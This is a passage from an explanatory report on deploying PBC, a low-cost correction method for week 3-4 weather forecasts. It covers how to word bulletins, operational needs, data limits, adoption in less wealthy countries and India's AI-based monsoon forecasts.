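White and colleagues (2017) point out that phrases such as "increased likelihood" and "normal conditions" refer to past climate, so people need to know that climate to understand them. A bulletin can avoid this by giving actual temperatures. In the earlier example of the town in July, PBC gave a 31.5% chance that the week would be in the warmest fifth, which meant an average of 25 °C or more. A clear version would be:

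> There is about a 3 in 10 chance that the week of 10 July will average 25 °C or more across the district. The usual chance is 2 in 10. We will update this forecast next Thursday.

Rounding to 3 in 10 loses nothing useful, since the method is not accurate to half a percentage point. Other wordings are shorter but mislead:

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "A hot week is likely" | The chance that it won't be in the warmest fifth is about 70% |
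| "A hot week is 50% more likely than usual" | Many people will hear a 50% chance |
| "A 30% chance of a heat wave" | The forecast is for a weekly average, which may hide a short heat wave or include none |
| "A 30% chance of a hot week in your town" | The forecast is for the average of a cell up to 165 km wide, and the town may be hotter or cooler |

The size of the area also matters when a manager is responsible for many cells. Texas covers about 30 of them. Suppose that each has a 15% chance of extreme cold. If all 30 always turned cold together, the chance of extreme cold somewhere in the state would be 15%. If they were independent, it would be

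$$1 - 0.85^{30} \approx 0.99$$

Neighbouring cells usually turn cold together, so the true figure lies between the two, probably closer to the first than it would for heavy rain. Because PBC gives separate odds for each cell, a state official who reads "15%" across the whole map knows that, on average, 15% of the state's area will be extremely cold, but not whether this means a small chance of a statewide emergency or a good chance of a local one.

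A weather service could solve this by treating the whole state as one area and training PBC on its average temperature. Guan and colleagues designed the method to work with any spatial grid. The statewide figure would suit the power grid operator, which has to meet everyone's demand at once, but a county would still need the figure for its own cell.

### Why managers leave these forecasts unused

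The best direct evidence comes from the British health services. For the case study of the 2018 cold wave, researchers held webinars and interviews with national health boards and public health agencies. Participants were interested, particularly once they understood what the forecasts could do. White and colleagues found two obstacles. The health services did little planning two to six weeks ahead, and they had limited capacity to respond to events of moderate probability.

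The second obstacle is serious for PBC because it can offer almost nothing but moderate probabilities. A good correction often makes a forecast look less decisive. An official who was reluctant to act on the raw forecast in the July example will be even more reluctant after the correction, although the corrected figure deserves more trust. A plan that links small steps to small probabilities would probably help this official more than a further improvement in forecast skill.

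White and colleagues (2017) describe a wider gap between useful information and information that people can use. Forecasters may assume their work is useful without knowing how managers make decisions. Managers may ignore a forecast because they do not see where it fits into those decisions or because they expect too much of it. They also often lack information on how accurate past forecasts have been, so they cannot judge when to rely on them.

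Before 2008, disaster managers in West Africa had little regular contact with climate scientists and found the scientists' forecasts largely incomprehensible. The managers were used to responding to disasters rather than preparing for them, and donors were reluctant to pay for disasters that were only probable. Rules agreed in advance help overcome that reluctance, because donors accept the risk of false alarms before anyone knows which warnings will be false.

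For heat, Nissan expects the main obstacles to be low awareness of the danger and a lack of capacity to respond to a forecast at any range. A subseasonal forecast is therefore a fairly low priority for a city without a heat plan. A first plan with a three-day trigger would give the city people and procedures that it could later activate earlier, using a subseasonal forecast.

Forecasters need feedback from the people they warn. Nigeria's weather service has issued malaria outlooks two to six weeks ahead, based on temperature and rainfall, but shared its real-time warnings only with the health ministry and one malaria programme. White and colleagues (2021) report that the lack of user feedback limited the chance for forecasters and users to improve the warnings together.

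Regular collaboration between forecasters and users increases the use of forecasts, according to research reviewed by White and colleagues (2017). A weather service and an emergency office could start by rehearsing with PBC. The service would run the method on a past season and hand over the forecasts one week at a time, without revealing the weather that followed. Each week, the managers would decide what to do and estimate what it would cost. They would experience their first run of false alarms before real money depended on their decisions.

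## What must a weather service add before it can use the tool?

The released code corrects forecasts and repeats the researchers' tests on past data. A weather service has to supply everything else, from a steady flow of forecasts to staff who can explain the results. As of early December 2026, no weather service had announced using PBC for an official forecast.

For example, a weather service might already receive ECMWF's forecasts and want to publish an outlook for weeks 3 and 4 every Thursday. Its country covers 20 grid cells, or about 540,000 km² near the equator.

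| Step | What the release supplies | What the service adds |
|---|---|---|
| Input forecast | Code that accepts any ensemble | Daily forecasts, and hindcasts from the same model |
| Local limits | Quintiles, or another number of ranges | Ranges that suit its users and its dry season |
| Observations | A correction towards ERA5 | A check against its own stations, or a replacement |
| Past-data test | The researchers' global experiments | Scores for its own territory and seasons |
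| Regular run | The correction | Scheduling, file checks and a backup |
| Model upgrades | Retraining | Monitoring and new tests |
| Publication | Probabilities | Wording and trained forecasters |

### Choosing a forecast to correct

PBC can correct any ensemble, but a weather service needs a model that has years of hindcasts and will still be running next year. A research model's forecast dates may not fit a weekly bulletin. For example, the FuXi-S2S forecasts that Guan and colleagues used for comparison had target weeks beginning on Tuesdays and Fridays in 2017, Wednesdays and Saturdays in 2018, and Thursdays and Sundays in 2019.

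A large centre with its own ensemble has the easiest task because it already holds the forecasts and hindcasts. Guan and colleagues describe PBC as a "drop-in replacement" for the routine correction, so the centre would mainly change the last step of its production. A service that receives another centre's forecasts, like the imaginary one, also has to arrange their delivery and accept that centre's schedule.

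Private forecasters can combine several centres' forecasts and set the ranges to suit one client, for example by placing a boundary at the temperature where a city's electricity demand jumps. Their customers should ask for scores from past years, since a company has little reason to publish bad ones.

A weather service can choose between models by testing them on a local question. Berkeley Science Review (2026) describes how a research initiative called HCWF tested all the available open-source AI models on when India's monsoon would begin. HCWF chose Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS, which were the cheapest to run and gave precise dates without too many misses or false alarms. Every model was overconfident, so the team blended the forecasts with historical records, much as Persistence++ does. The imaginary service could compare the two or three ensembles it can obtain in a similar way.

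### Setting local limits

Many services publish outlooks in three categories: below, near and above normal. To produce these, a service has to train PBC on two limits instead of four, which the method allows. It can't merge quintiles instead, because the limit at one third falls inside the second quintile.

Rainfall skill scores need care in a dry season, because a forecast can score well without predicting anything. Suppose that 65% of weeks at that time of year bring no rain. The limits at 20, 40 and 60% are then all zero, and no week can fall below them. The preprint's scoring rule still assigns climatology chances of 20, 40 and 60% that one will. A forecast that sets those three chances to zero, and otherwise follows climatology, has a skill of 0.78. Guan and colleagues exclude places where the top limit is also zero, but that rule would not exclude this one. ERA5 often contains a little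 drizzle where gauges record none, so the problem may appear only when the service switches to gauge data.

Guan and colleagues score temperature and rainfall only in cells that are at least half land, which can exclude small islands. A cell near Jamaica covers about 26,000 km² and the island only 11,000 km², so no cell there qualifies. Jamaica's weather service would have to correct cells that are mostly sea and find out how closely conditions in those cells follow the weather on the island.

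### Checking ERA5 against local stations

The release corrects forecasts towards ERA5, but the public will judge them by local thermometers and rain gauges. The service should first check whether its own station records agree with ERA5 on which weeks were unusual.

A constant difference between ERA5 and a station's record does no harm. If a hill station is always 3 °C cooler than the ERA5 average for its grid cell, the same weeks are warm in both records, so the service can train PBC on ERA5 and print the station's own quintile limits in the bulletin. The forecast becomes less useful when the two records rank weeks differently, as may happen with mountain rainfall. The service could measure this by counting how often a week falls in the same quintile in both records, which would happen 20% of the time if they were unrelated.

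If agreement is poor, the service can train PBC on its own measurements, but the full calculation needs records going back 40 years. The method trains on 20 years of hindcasts and compares each one with limits from the 20 years before it. A service with only 25 years of good data would have to use one fixed set of limits, and would probably lose part of the correction for warming. The service would also have to average its station measurements over each grid cell, fill gaps in the record and adjust for stations that have moved.

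### Testing PBC on the country's own weather

Guan and colleagues found gains in every region they examined, but most countries are much smaller than those regions. The service should repeat the test on its own 20 cells, using ECMWF's archived forecasts, which go back to May 2015.

One season is too short for a live trial. Scores vary so much that the forecast in the earlier example, with correct odds and a true skill of 0.08, has about one chance in four of looking worse than climatology after 13 weeks. In a single cell, the service would need about 110 separate weeks for the average gain to be twice its typical sampling error. Nine years of archived forecasts are just enough, with about 117 separate weeks for each season. The other 19 cells add less evidence than 19 independent cells would, because neighbouring cells share much of the same weather.

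The service should compare PBC with climatology, with the routine correction and with a simple method such as LPM, the runner-up in the winter competition. If PBC barely beats LPM, which takes 100 extra lines of code, the simpler method may be the better choice for a small staff. Before the test, the service should decide how large a gain would justify the change.

### Running it every week

The PBC team learned early that a live system can fail because its data is missing. During the Rodeo, the team's first forecasting contest, Lester Mackey and his teammates often waited until the day before a deadline so that they could use the newest data. Once, they found their data source empty, according to Microsoft's *Predicting the ‘holy grail’ of climate forecasting*.

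As a backup for week 3, a service with a weekly bulletin can republish the previous bulletin's week 4 forecast, which covers the same seven days, with a note about its age. For week 4, it can use the provider's own outlook or, if that is unavailable, climatology.

Before each correction, the program should check that the forecast has all its runs, the right dates and plausible values. If the training data look damaged, the service can reuse the last good weights, because a few extra days barely change a 20-year record.

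The service can also combine PBC with other forecasts and set the weights from recent scores. Microsoft's *Subseasonal Climate Forecasting* describes PoolD, an open-source library for this from the same research group. Its algorithms allow for late scores. A week 4 forecast can't be scored until about day 37, because it ends on day 32 and preliminary ERA5 data take about five days to arrive. By then the service has issued five more bulletins. The algorithms limit how much worse the combination can do over time than the best fixed combination chosen in hindsight. They can't prevent a bad bulletin in the first week of a data fault, so the service still needs the file checks.

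### Adapting to upgrades

In June 2023, ECMWF increased its forecasts from 51 runs on Mondays and Thursdays to 101 runs every day. In November 2024, it moved its hindcasts from Mondays and Thursdays to odd-numbered dates. Both changes gave PBC more data, but either could break a program written for the old schedule.

An upgrade to the model itself is harder to notice, because the files may look the same. PBC retrains every day, but only on existing hindcasts, which ECMWF makes for about 180 dates a year. If the service adds new hindcasts as they appear and keeps the old ones, then a month after an upgrade only about one twelfth of the cases used to fit Persistence++ come from the new model, so the correction would still mostly reflect the old one.

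The service should therefore keep the routine correction running alongside PBC and compare their scores, especially in the year after an upgrade. A large centre can avoid most of the problem by making a full set of hindcasts before it switches models.

### Explaining the forecast

Forecasters will have to answer the question of why the chance of a hot week has risen. Half of PBC makes this fairly easy, because Persistence++ adds up only a few terms. In the earlier example of the town in July, it raised the chance of a week in the warmest fifth from the usual 20% to 30%. Comparing each term with its usual value shows where the 10 points came from:

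| Reason | Change in the chance |
|---|---|
| ECMWF's forecast leans warm | +6 points |
| Mid-June was in the warmest fifth | +3 points |
| Recent Julys have been warmer than the older record | +1 point |
| Late May was not in the warmest fifth | Less than −1 point |

A forecaster could tell a journalist that most of the increase comes from the model and some of it from the warm June. The release provides the weights behind this breakdown, but the service would have to build a display to show it.

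Forecasters may also want to adjust the result when they have information that PBC cannot take as input. For example, the winds around the pole broke down on 10 November 2026, and Snell reports that 45 of AIFS-SUBS's runs had predicted this 17 days ahead. A forecaster who expects cold to follow might raise the forecast probability of cold. The service should save and score both the original and adjusted forecasts to learn whether the adjustments help.

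### What happened to the forerunner?

The team released the code for ABC, PBC's predecessor, with a regularly updated dataset. The dataset covers only the contiguous United States, so users elsewhere had to assemble their own data to try the method.

Two researchers in China, Wu and Ji (2026), have done this. In *Adaptive bias correction for subseasonal temperature forecasting in East Asia*, they applied ABC to temperature forecasts from ECMWF and from CFSv2, the older US model, and compared it with the raw forecasts and with conventional debiasing. ABC reduced errors at every range they tested and made the geographic pattern of temperatures more accurate. The benefits were particularly clear during winter cold surges and summer hot periods.

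Neither researcher belonged to the original team, so the study is useful evidence that outsiders can apply the approach to another climate. It is weaker evidence for PBC because Wu and Ji tested temperature but not rainfall, and measured the size of errors rather than the quality of probabilities. A correction can reduce errors just by moving every forecast closer to normal, but the gains in unusually cold and hot periods suggest that ABC did more.

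The study also does not extend to official use. ABC had been public for three years by 2026, but Microsoft's project page lists contests, datasets and benchmarks and no weather service that uses it. Free code and good scores have evidently not been enough to get weather services to adopt it.

### Who is using PBC?

ECMWF has the closest connection to PBC, since two of its researchers co-wrote the paper, but it has not announced that it will replace its routine correction. Its newest subseasonal charts, from AIFS-SUBS, show departures from the model's own hindcast average, a simple correction of the kind PBC improves on.

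In the United States, NOAA co-sponsored the Rodeo, and Mouatadid and colleagues acknowledge a NOAA grant for their work on ABC. But neither NOAA nor its National Weather Service has announced a trial of PBC.

NOAA has brought outside research into its forecasts for this range before. R&D World's *New Weather Forecasting Model Could Help Advance NOAA’s 3-4 Week Outlooks* (2017) describes SubX, a two-year project led by the University of Miami that gave forecasters at NOAA's Climate Prediction Center a new set of model forecasts to consult for their official outlook. Forecasters could start using PBC the same way, as one more map to compare with their own for a year or two.

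Microsoft's MSN Weather team helped build the competition entry, and one author works for the data company DTN. Neither company has said that it sells or publishes PBC forecasts. Judah Cohen says Kenya's weather service is experimenting with PBC for monsoon forecasts. It is the only named user outside the team.

### Options for a service with little computing power

A small service can get a longer outlook without installing PBC. The main free or low-cost options are:

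| Option | How far ahead | Work for the service | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large centre's finished outlook | Up to six weeks | Interpreting and wording it | The centre chooses the correction and the categories |
| Forecast-in-a-Box | Depends on the model | Running software on a desktop-like machine | Starting conditions still come from a supercomputer |
| Google's WeatherNext | 15 days | Running the model | Ends before week 3 |
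| PBC on a forecast it already receives | Tested for weeks 3 and 4 | All the steps above | Needs hindcasts and someone to maintain the code |

Using the finished outlook takes the least work. For Christmas week 2026 (21–28 December), ECMWF's AIFS-SUBS chart showed most of Europe about 1 °C warmer than normal. Snell notes that such a chart indicates a shift in the odds rather than a precise forecast. But a map in degrees doesn't show how much the odds have shifted, so a planner who acts at a 30% probability could not use it directly.

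Forecast-in-a-Box gives a service more control. Remete describes its pilot in Malawi, which grew out of work that the country's weather service and the Norwegian Meteorological Institute began in 2019. Forecasters there first used the software in 2025, and ECMWF redesigned it in 2026. The forecasters can now run a version of Bris, a Norwegian AI model, that its developers tuned for Africa with local expertise. Lene Østvand, who manages the Norwegian side of the project, considers the model "good enough for this pilot" and expects to adjust it. The pilot shows that a small service can run such a model, but Remete gives no figures for the accuracy of its forecasts.

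WeatherNext is useful closer to the event. Washenko (2026) reports in *Google open-sources an AI model it says can help with earlier hurricane warnings* that it predicts the track and strength of storms up to 15 days ahead. PBC's week 3 begins on day 19, so an agency could use both tools at different stages of the same plan.

PBC needs less computing than any of the AI models but more work on data. A service that has no programmer should start with the finished outlook. One that already runs Forecast-in-a-Box might later add PBC as a plugin, because users can write plugins for their own models and processing steps. Nobody has announced a PBC plugin, and it would still need a subseasonal ensemble and its hindcasts.

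### One central run or many local ones?

ECMWF could run PBC once for the whole world and send every country the result. PBC corrects each grid cell using that cell's own record, so a local run with the same ensemble, limits and ERA5 data would produce almost the same numbers. If each service ran PBC itself, dozens of them would have to maintain separate copies of a calculation that takes one computer a few minutes.

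A central provider could also run the correction better in some ways. ECMWF has its forecasts on the day it makes them, while users of the free archive have to wait. It also knows when its model will change, and its staff could check the input files once for everyone. ECMWF may soon provide part of this as a side effect of the competition, because it plans to publish entries straight after each deadline, which would let any service download MicroEnsemble's forecasts. But the team has not promised to keep competing, so a service should not build an official product on those forecasts.

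The main argument for local control is that a central run can't use information that only the local service has, such as its station records, how much rain floods its capital and when farmers plant. The service may also have to defend a forecast in public, which is difficult if nobody on the staff knows how it was made.

Local work also builds skills. Lucy Mtilatila, who directs Malawi's weather service, told ECMWF that because her staff took part throughout the pilot, "the capacity and knowledge remain with us". Florian Pappenberger, ECMWF's director-general, says the portable system strengthens users' sovereignty. A service that uses PBC gains only some of this independence, because it still relies on another centre's forecasts.

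Separate runs do offer some protection against mistakes. The data fault that spoiled MicroEnsemble's contest entries in spring 2026 affected only that team. In a central run, the same fault would have reached every country at once.

For most services, the central run is the better starting point, because a local run adds little unless it changes the observations, the limits or the variable. ECMWF could publish global PBC probabilities, including several limits for extremes, and make the hindcasts easy to download. A service with good station records could then train its own version and use the central one as a check and a backup. Other services could spend their time on the test for their territory and on wording the bulletin, which they would have to do either way.

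## What would less wealthy countries gain, and what stands in their way?

Less wealthy countries could get better rainfall forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 with almost no computing power. They may gain more than average, because many lie in the tropics, where weather this far ahead is somewhat easier to forecast. But they often lack the rain gauges to check the forecasts, the staff to run them and the means to get a warning to every household.

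Guan and colleagues describe PBC as a "low-overhead strategy" that weather centres, including those with few resources, can use to improve "their existing forecast products". A centre must already have a subseasonal forecast, and people who use it, before PBC can help.

### A stronger signal in the tropics

For decades, the cost of computing was a large part of what kept less wealthy countries from producing reliable forecasts. The Rockefeller Foundation puts the cost of a supercomputer for this work at around $100 million. PBC's daily calculation should take minutes on a desktop computer, and a weather service can apply it to forecasts that ECMWF has already paid to produce.

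The slow influences on the weather are also strongest in the tropics, where El Niño and the Madden–Julian oscillation originate. ResU-Net, the neural-network correction that Mengist and Seo tested, had more than twice as much skill at predicting week 6 temperatures in the tropics as in the Northern Hemisphere.

*Subseasonal Precipitation Prediction for Africa* (2021), by Felipe de Andrade and colleagues, compared how well forecasts from ECMWF, Britain and the United States predicted African rainfall. ECMWF's were the most skilful, and East Africa was the easiest region to forecast. Skill fell sharply by weeks 3 and 4, but some remained, especially in wet regions during their rainy seasons. The forecasts were overconfident at every range, and the researchers recommended correcting them. Persistence++, the regression half of PBC, is designed to reduce this kind of error.

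Part of the tropics' advantage in temperature scores comes from warming alone, which raises scores more there than in cooler climates. For example, if the climate has warmed by 0.3 °C relative to the 20-year baseline, a tropical town whose weekly temperatures typically vary by 0.6 °C would see the chance of a week in the warmest fifth rise from 20% to 37%. In a cooler town where they vary by 2 °C, the chance would rise only to 24%. Very warm weeks in the tropics may also be less than 1 °C above normal, which few people would notice.

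Tropical rainfall can be hard to forecast even at short range, because much of it comes from local thunderstorms. Peter Vogel and colleagues found in 2018 that uncorrected forecasts for northern tropical Africa often did worse than climatology one to five days ahead. Weekly totals over large areas are easier to forecast, but results from East Africa do not apply to the whole continent.

A strong El Niño was under way in November 2026. Celeste Saulo, head of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), said it "could be literally off our monitoring charts" (Global Issues, *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives*, 2026). Strong El Niños usually make tropical weather more predictable. But PBC has no input for El Niño, and its 20-year record includes only a few strong ones.

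### How strong is the evidence for each region?

Guan and colleagues divided the world into rectangular regions, and PBC beat both the raw and debiased ECMWF forecasts in each one. They distinguish gains that are statistically significant over both forecasts from those significant over only one, so the evidence is stronger in some regions than in others.

On the global map, PBC beat debiased ECMWF rainfall forecasts in 98% of land cells, which leaves about 200 cells where it did not. Africa outside the Sahara and Latin America each have around 800 land cells, so even if every failure were in one of these regions, PBC would still have improved rainfall forecasts in at least about three quarters of it. South Asia has only about 200 cells, so the failures could cover the whole region. For temperature, PBC failed to improve forecasts in about 800 cells worldwide, which could cover any one of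 the three regions.

The gains are also small. Raw ECMWF rainfall forecasts had an average RPSS of 0.023 over 2016 to 2024, and PBC tripled it to about 0.07. That is close to the 0.08 in the earlier example, where a forecast with correct odds raised the chance of the top quintile from 20% to 30%. A ministry can expect shifts of roughly this size, perhaps larger in East Africa and smaller where the signal is weaker.

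### When ERA5 is wrong

All these scores measure agreement with ERA5, which is least certain where few observations are available to correct it. ERA5 uses weather station readings for temperature but almost no gauges for rainfall. Its rainfall estimates come from short forecasts by a 2016 version of ECMWF's model, kept close to reality by satellite and other data. These estimates may therefore share some faults with the forecasts that PBC corrects.

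An invented example shows how much this could matter. The earlier forecast gives a 30% chance of a very wet week on a third of occasions and 15% on the rest. Suppose these odds are exactly right when checked against ERA5, but only half of the weeks that ERA5 puts in the wettest fifth really belong there, and ERA5's mistakes are unrelated to the forecast.

| | When the forecast gives 30% | When the forecast gives 15% | Skill (BSS) |
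|---|---|---|---|
| Very wet according to ERA5 | 30% | 15% | 0.03 |
| Very wet according to local gauges | 24% | 18% | −0.01 |

The forecast scores better than climatology when checked against ERA5, but worse when checked against gauge measurements. The agency in the depot example acts when the forecast chance reaches 25%, so it would spend money on every 30% warning even though the real chance is only 24%.

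Changes in the observing network can also cause errors in PBC. If a country's stations close, ERA5's temperatures there may shift slightly up or down, and PBC would treat the shift as a change in the climate.

CHIRPS, a free dataset that combines satellite images with rain gauge readings, could replace ERA5's rainfall data. It begins in 1981, just early enough for PBC's full calculation. CHIRPS infers rain from cold, high cloud tops and can miss rain from lower clouds, which is common on some coasts and mountains. Several African weather services have worked with the International Research Institute for Climate and Society to build better records, which combine satellite data with gauge readings the services had never shared abroad. A service with such a record should use it to test PBC, even if it trains the method on ERA5.

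### The cost of observing the weather

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the COP31 climate conference in November 2026 that some European countries have more weather stations meeting global standards than all of Africa, and that no one can warn people about hazards that go unobserved.

The WMO's minimum standard calls for a surface station about every 200 km and, every 500 km, a station that launches a weather balloon twice a day to measure the air above. The imaginary country of the previous section, with 540,000 km² and 20 grid cells, would need about 14 surface stations and two balloon stations. The balloon stations would launch 1,460 balloons a year. If the equipment for each launch cost $200, the launches would cost about $290,000 a year before salaries, far more than the computing for PBC. At least six of the 20 cells would still have no surface station.

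New stations would first improve warnings for the next few days, because the starting state of the atmosphere matters less by week 3. They would help PBC later by giving it a better record to learn from, but a station that opens in 2027 will not have 20 years of data until 2047. Countries can get faster results by digitizing old measurements. Many weather services still hold decades of rainfall readings on paper, and typing them into a database costs much less than buying weather balloons.

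The Systematic Observations Financing Facility, a UN fund, pays poorer countries to build weather stations and keep them running. Paying for upkeep is important because donors have often bought equipment that later broke down for lack of spare parts. Another fund's operational plan for 2026 to 2030 (CREWS, 2026) covers the least developed countries and small island states. It aims to give the people most at risk there reliable warnings by 2030, three years after the UN's deadline for protecting everyone on Earth. The CREWS steering committee has also asked for a paper on using new technologies in warning systems, so it might be open to a proposal to test PBC.

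The UN says its warning initiative has raised some $2 billion since 2022 and that around 160 countries are receiving support. An equal split would give each country $12.5 million, or about $3 million a year. The money has to pay for forecasts, communications and local volunteers as well as weather stations.

### How many countries have a warning system?

In 2026, 136 countries (70%) reported having an early warning system that covers several hazards. A year earlier, the figure was 119 (60%), and only 43% of small island states had such a system, according to WMO's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025). The widest gaps in 2026 were in the least developed countries, small island states and countries affected by conflict. About one in five people still have no early warning, according to NewsNext's *One in five people still lack early warning systems* (2026).

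The number of African countries reporting a warning system rose from 14 in 2015 to 41 in 2026, according to PreventionWeb. That is about three quarters of the continent's countries, slightly above the world average, even though Africa has few weather stations. Governments report these figures themselves, and a country can report a system that misses most storms, so the count is better for tracking progress than for finding out who would receive a warning.

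Global Issues reports that disaster death rates are 6.1 times as high in countries with limited or moderate warning systems as in countries with substantial or comprehensive ones. Warnings are probably only part of the reason, because countries with good warning systems also tend to have stronger buildings, better hospitals and more money. Still, a country without a working three-day warning system should build one before adding forecasts for two to six weeks ahead.

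### Staff, connections and foreign data

A weather service with a slow internet connection may still be able to use PBC. At 2 megabits a second, the 28 gigabytes of global hindcasts would take 31 hours to download. Data for the imaginary country's 20 cells take up about 20 megabytes and would download in less than two minutes at the same speed. A service that downloads only its own region could lose power for a day and still produce a useful forecast, because a forecast for week 3 is still useful a day late.

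Staff are harder to find. One person could run the weekly correction, but the weather service would lose it if that person left for a better-paid job. The service needs at least two people who understand the code and can tell a damaged file from an unusual forecast. They also have other duties, so time spent on the week 3 forecast leaves less for urgent work such as forecasting the next day's thunderstorms.

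Even if every weather service had good programmers, it would still depend on foreign data. The forecasts, the hindcasts and ERA5 all come from ECMWF, and none of its member states is in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Governments there have no vote on whether the centre keeps producing hindcasts every second day or spends the money on something else. A regional agreement under which ECMWF gives notice of such changes would cost little.

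### Africa's regional centres

Regional centres could do much of this work for small weather services. The IGAD Climate Prediction and Applications Centre (ICPAC) in Nairobi serves 11 countries in eastern Africa, and the African Centre of Meteorological Applications for Development (ACMAD) in Niamey serves the whole continent. If ICPAC ran PBC once for its region, two programmers could do the work that would otherwise take 22. ICPAC could also test the method on rainfall records from all 11 countries, which would include many more extreme weeks than any one country's records.

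Both centres have already worked with real-time subseasonal forecasts. The international research archive at the time released these forecasts three weeks late, but from late 2019 a pilot gave 16 projects around the world immediate access. One of them was African SWIFT, a British-funded programme in which ICPAC, ACMAD and the weather services of Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal produced forecasts with the people who would use them, including farmers' advisers, health officials and energy planners.

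This experience makes the centres better candidates for PBC than a service starting from nothing. But the funding and the special access to data both had end dates, which is a weakness of pilots. The archive's shorter delay and ECMWF's open licence have since made data access less of a problem. Guan and colleagues note that evidence for the value of subseasonal forecasts often comes from isolated case studies, each with its own custom correction. If several African centres used PBC, they could compare results and share fixes to the code.

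Kenya's experiment with PBC for its monsoon rains would be a good place to start. The Kenya Meteorological Department could publish how well the forecasts matched local rain gauges, including in seasons when they failed, and ICPAC could repeat the test in neighbouring countries.

### India's monsoon forecasts

India has gone furthest in giving people with low incomes AI-based forecasts weeks in advance. In 2025, its agriculture ministry told 38 million farmers four weeks ahead when the monsoon was forecast to begin. The ministry worked with the University of Chicago, whose Human-Centered Weather Forecasts (HCWF) initiative had chosen the AI-based models NeuralGCM and AIFS for the task.

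The start of the monsoon matters because many farmers have no irrigation. If they sow after an early shower and two dry weeks follow, the seedlings may die, and the farmers then have to buy seed again. Waiting too long loses them part of the growing season.

Google's NeuralGCM solves the equations for large-scale air movements and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as clouds, while ECMWF's AIFS relies entirely on a neural network. *University of Chicago's Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes how the team blended the two models with historical rainfall observations from the India Meteorological Department. This produced probabilities for when the rains would start locally, so farmers in different districts received different forecasts.

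Neither model was built for this task. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access (2026)* notes that developers usually train AI models to reduce average errors over the whole globe, at time steps of less than a day. Most of these models also learned from ERA5 rainfall, which has known shortcomings. Some still predicted the monsoon's start skilfully. This is encouraging for PBC because it suggests that a model trained on a flawed record can still produce useful forecasts, provided that researchers check them against local people's needs.

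In 2025, the monsoon rains reached Kerala, in the far south, on 24 May, the earliest date since 2009, so farmers further north might have expected an early start too. Then the monsoon stopped moving north for about 20 days. The forecasts predicted this pause, according to Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*, and farmers received weekly updates by text message. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* reports that the system accurately predicted the monsoon's start up to a month ahead.

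All three organisations took part in the project, and one season is too little evidence to tell how often such a forecast is right. But the pause was unusual, so a forecast based only on the historical record would probably have missed it.

Evidence on how farmers responded is more mixed. One farmer told Precision Development, "I have increased trust in the forecast." The agriculture ministry reported that 31–52% of farmers in a telephone survey in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar said they had changed their planting decisions. The survey had no comparison group, and farmers change their plans every year for other reasons.

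A randomised trial by Fiona Burlig and colleagues gives stronger evidence, although its forecast did not come from these AI models. They offered monsoon forecasts to farmers in some of 250 villages in Telangana and compared them with farmers in others. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land. Those who received good news spent more on seed and other supplies. The trial suggests that farmers will act on a forecast weeks ahead if it covers a decision they already have to make.

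The project's supporters call the return on investment "incredibly high". This is plausible. Sending five messages to each of 38 million farmers, at one US cent per message, would cost $1.9 million. Farmers' total gains would match that cost if one in 100 gained $5. Testing and running the models costs extra, but very little per farmer.

There is less evidence for 2026. Outlook Business describes AI as part of India's weather forecasting that year and attributes "1km-grid accuracy" to the India Meteorological Department's approach. But a 1 km grid refers to the forecast's level of detail, and a detailed forecast can still be wrong. Scores showing how well forecasts predicted the start of the 2026 monsoon in each district would be much more informative, especially as El Niño often weakens the Indian monsoon.

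Other countries can copy the models that worked in India more easily than the conditions there, which include more than a century of rainfall records and a government system for texting farmers. Hassanzadeh, one of the HCWF researchers, told SciDev.Net in *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* that more is possible in other regions once researchers have properly tested the forecasts there. He said this also requires resources to produce forecasts in real time and distribute them widely.

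PBC has not had a trial of this kind. Its weekly rainfall odds don't give a start date for the rainy season, which may depend on several wet days without a long dry spell afterward. A weather service could define the event it needs and train PBC on that.

### From the bulletin to the household

In Rwanda's Karongi district, a tea farmer learned that heavy rain was expected within 48 hours. The warning came through women's cooperatives, text messages, local radio and loudspeakers. It gave the farmer enough time to reinforce terraces, clear water channels and store dried tea leaves.

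Two days were enough for everything this household had to do, as they are for many other families. Such families would gain little from hearing three weeks earlier that the chance of a very wet week had risen from 20% to 30%. India's experience suggests that the main exception is farmers choosing when to sow. The district office would gain more than most families, because it could check the loudspeakers, repair a culvert and make sure the cooperatives' phone lists were up to date.

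A service that sends subseasonal odds to households needs to test the message first. Precision Development worked with Indian farmers to make sure they understood the forecasts and could act on them. Text messages alone would miss people who share a phone or cannot read, while radio can reach them in their own language. The service should also send updates, because a family that hears only the first forecast may still be preparing for rain after the odds have returned to normal.

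### Will AI narrow the gap?

University of Chicago researchers conclude in a September 2026 report, supported by the Rockefeller Foundation, that AI could narrow or widen the forecasting gap between rich and poor countries. AI has made locally tailored forecasts affordable for low- and middle-income countries, so the researchers call the present gap "a choice rather than a necessity". But without deliberate action, they expect AI to leave behind the same people that conventional forecasting did.

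The researchers focus on health. In WMO figures from 2023, 81% of national weather services said they provided climate services for health, but only 23% of health ministries had a disease surveillance system that used weather information. The researchers attribute much of this gap to forecasts that were not designed for a particular decision. They want health authorities to specify which decisions need weather information, and how far ahead, so that forecasters know what to build.

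According to the report, forecasts for two to four weeks ahead have received the least investment. In an exercise in Nigeria, nearly every preparation that participants named required weeks of notice, but the forecast products they asked for did not match that need. PBC was made for this range, so it could help fill the gap. The cheap 10-day AI forecasts that the Rockefeller Foundation highlights do not reach that far ahead.

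The University of Chicago also helped run India's monsoon project, so it has a stake in more spending on AI forecasts. Its advice to start from the decision is still sound, partly because doing so can show when a new forecast is unnecessary. In one of the report's examples, a malaria programme with two to four weeks' notice could spray houses and treat breeding sites when this would do the most good, instead of following a fixed calendar. But mosquitoes usually take a week or more to develop after rain fills their breeding sites, and cases rise later still. A programme could therefore measure the rain after it falls and still have some time to act. Before a health ministry pays anyone to run PBC, it should check whether spraying would be better timed with the forecast than with a rain gauge.
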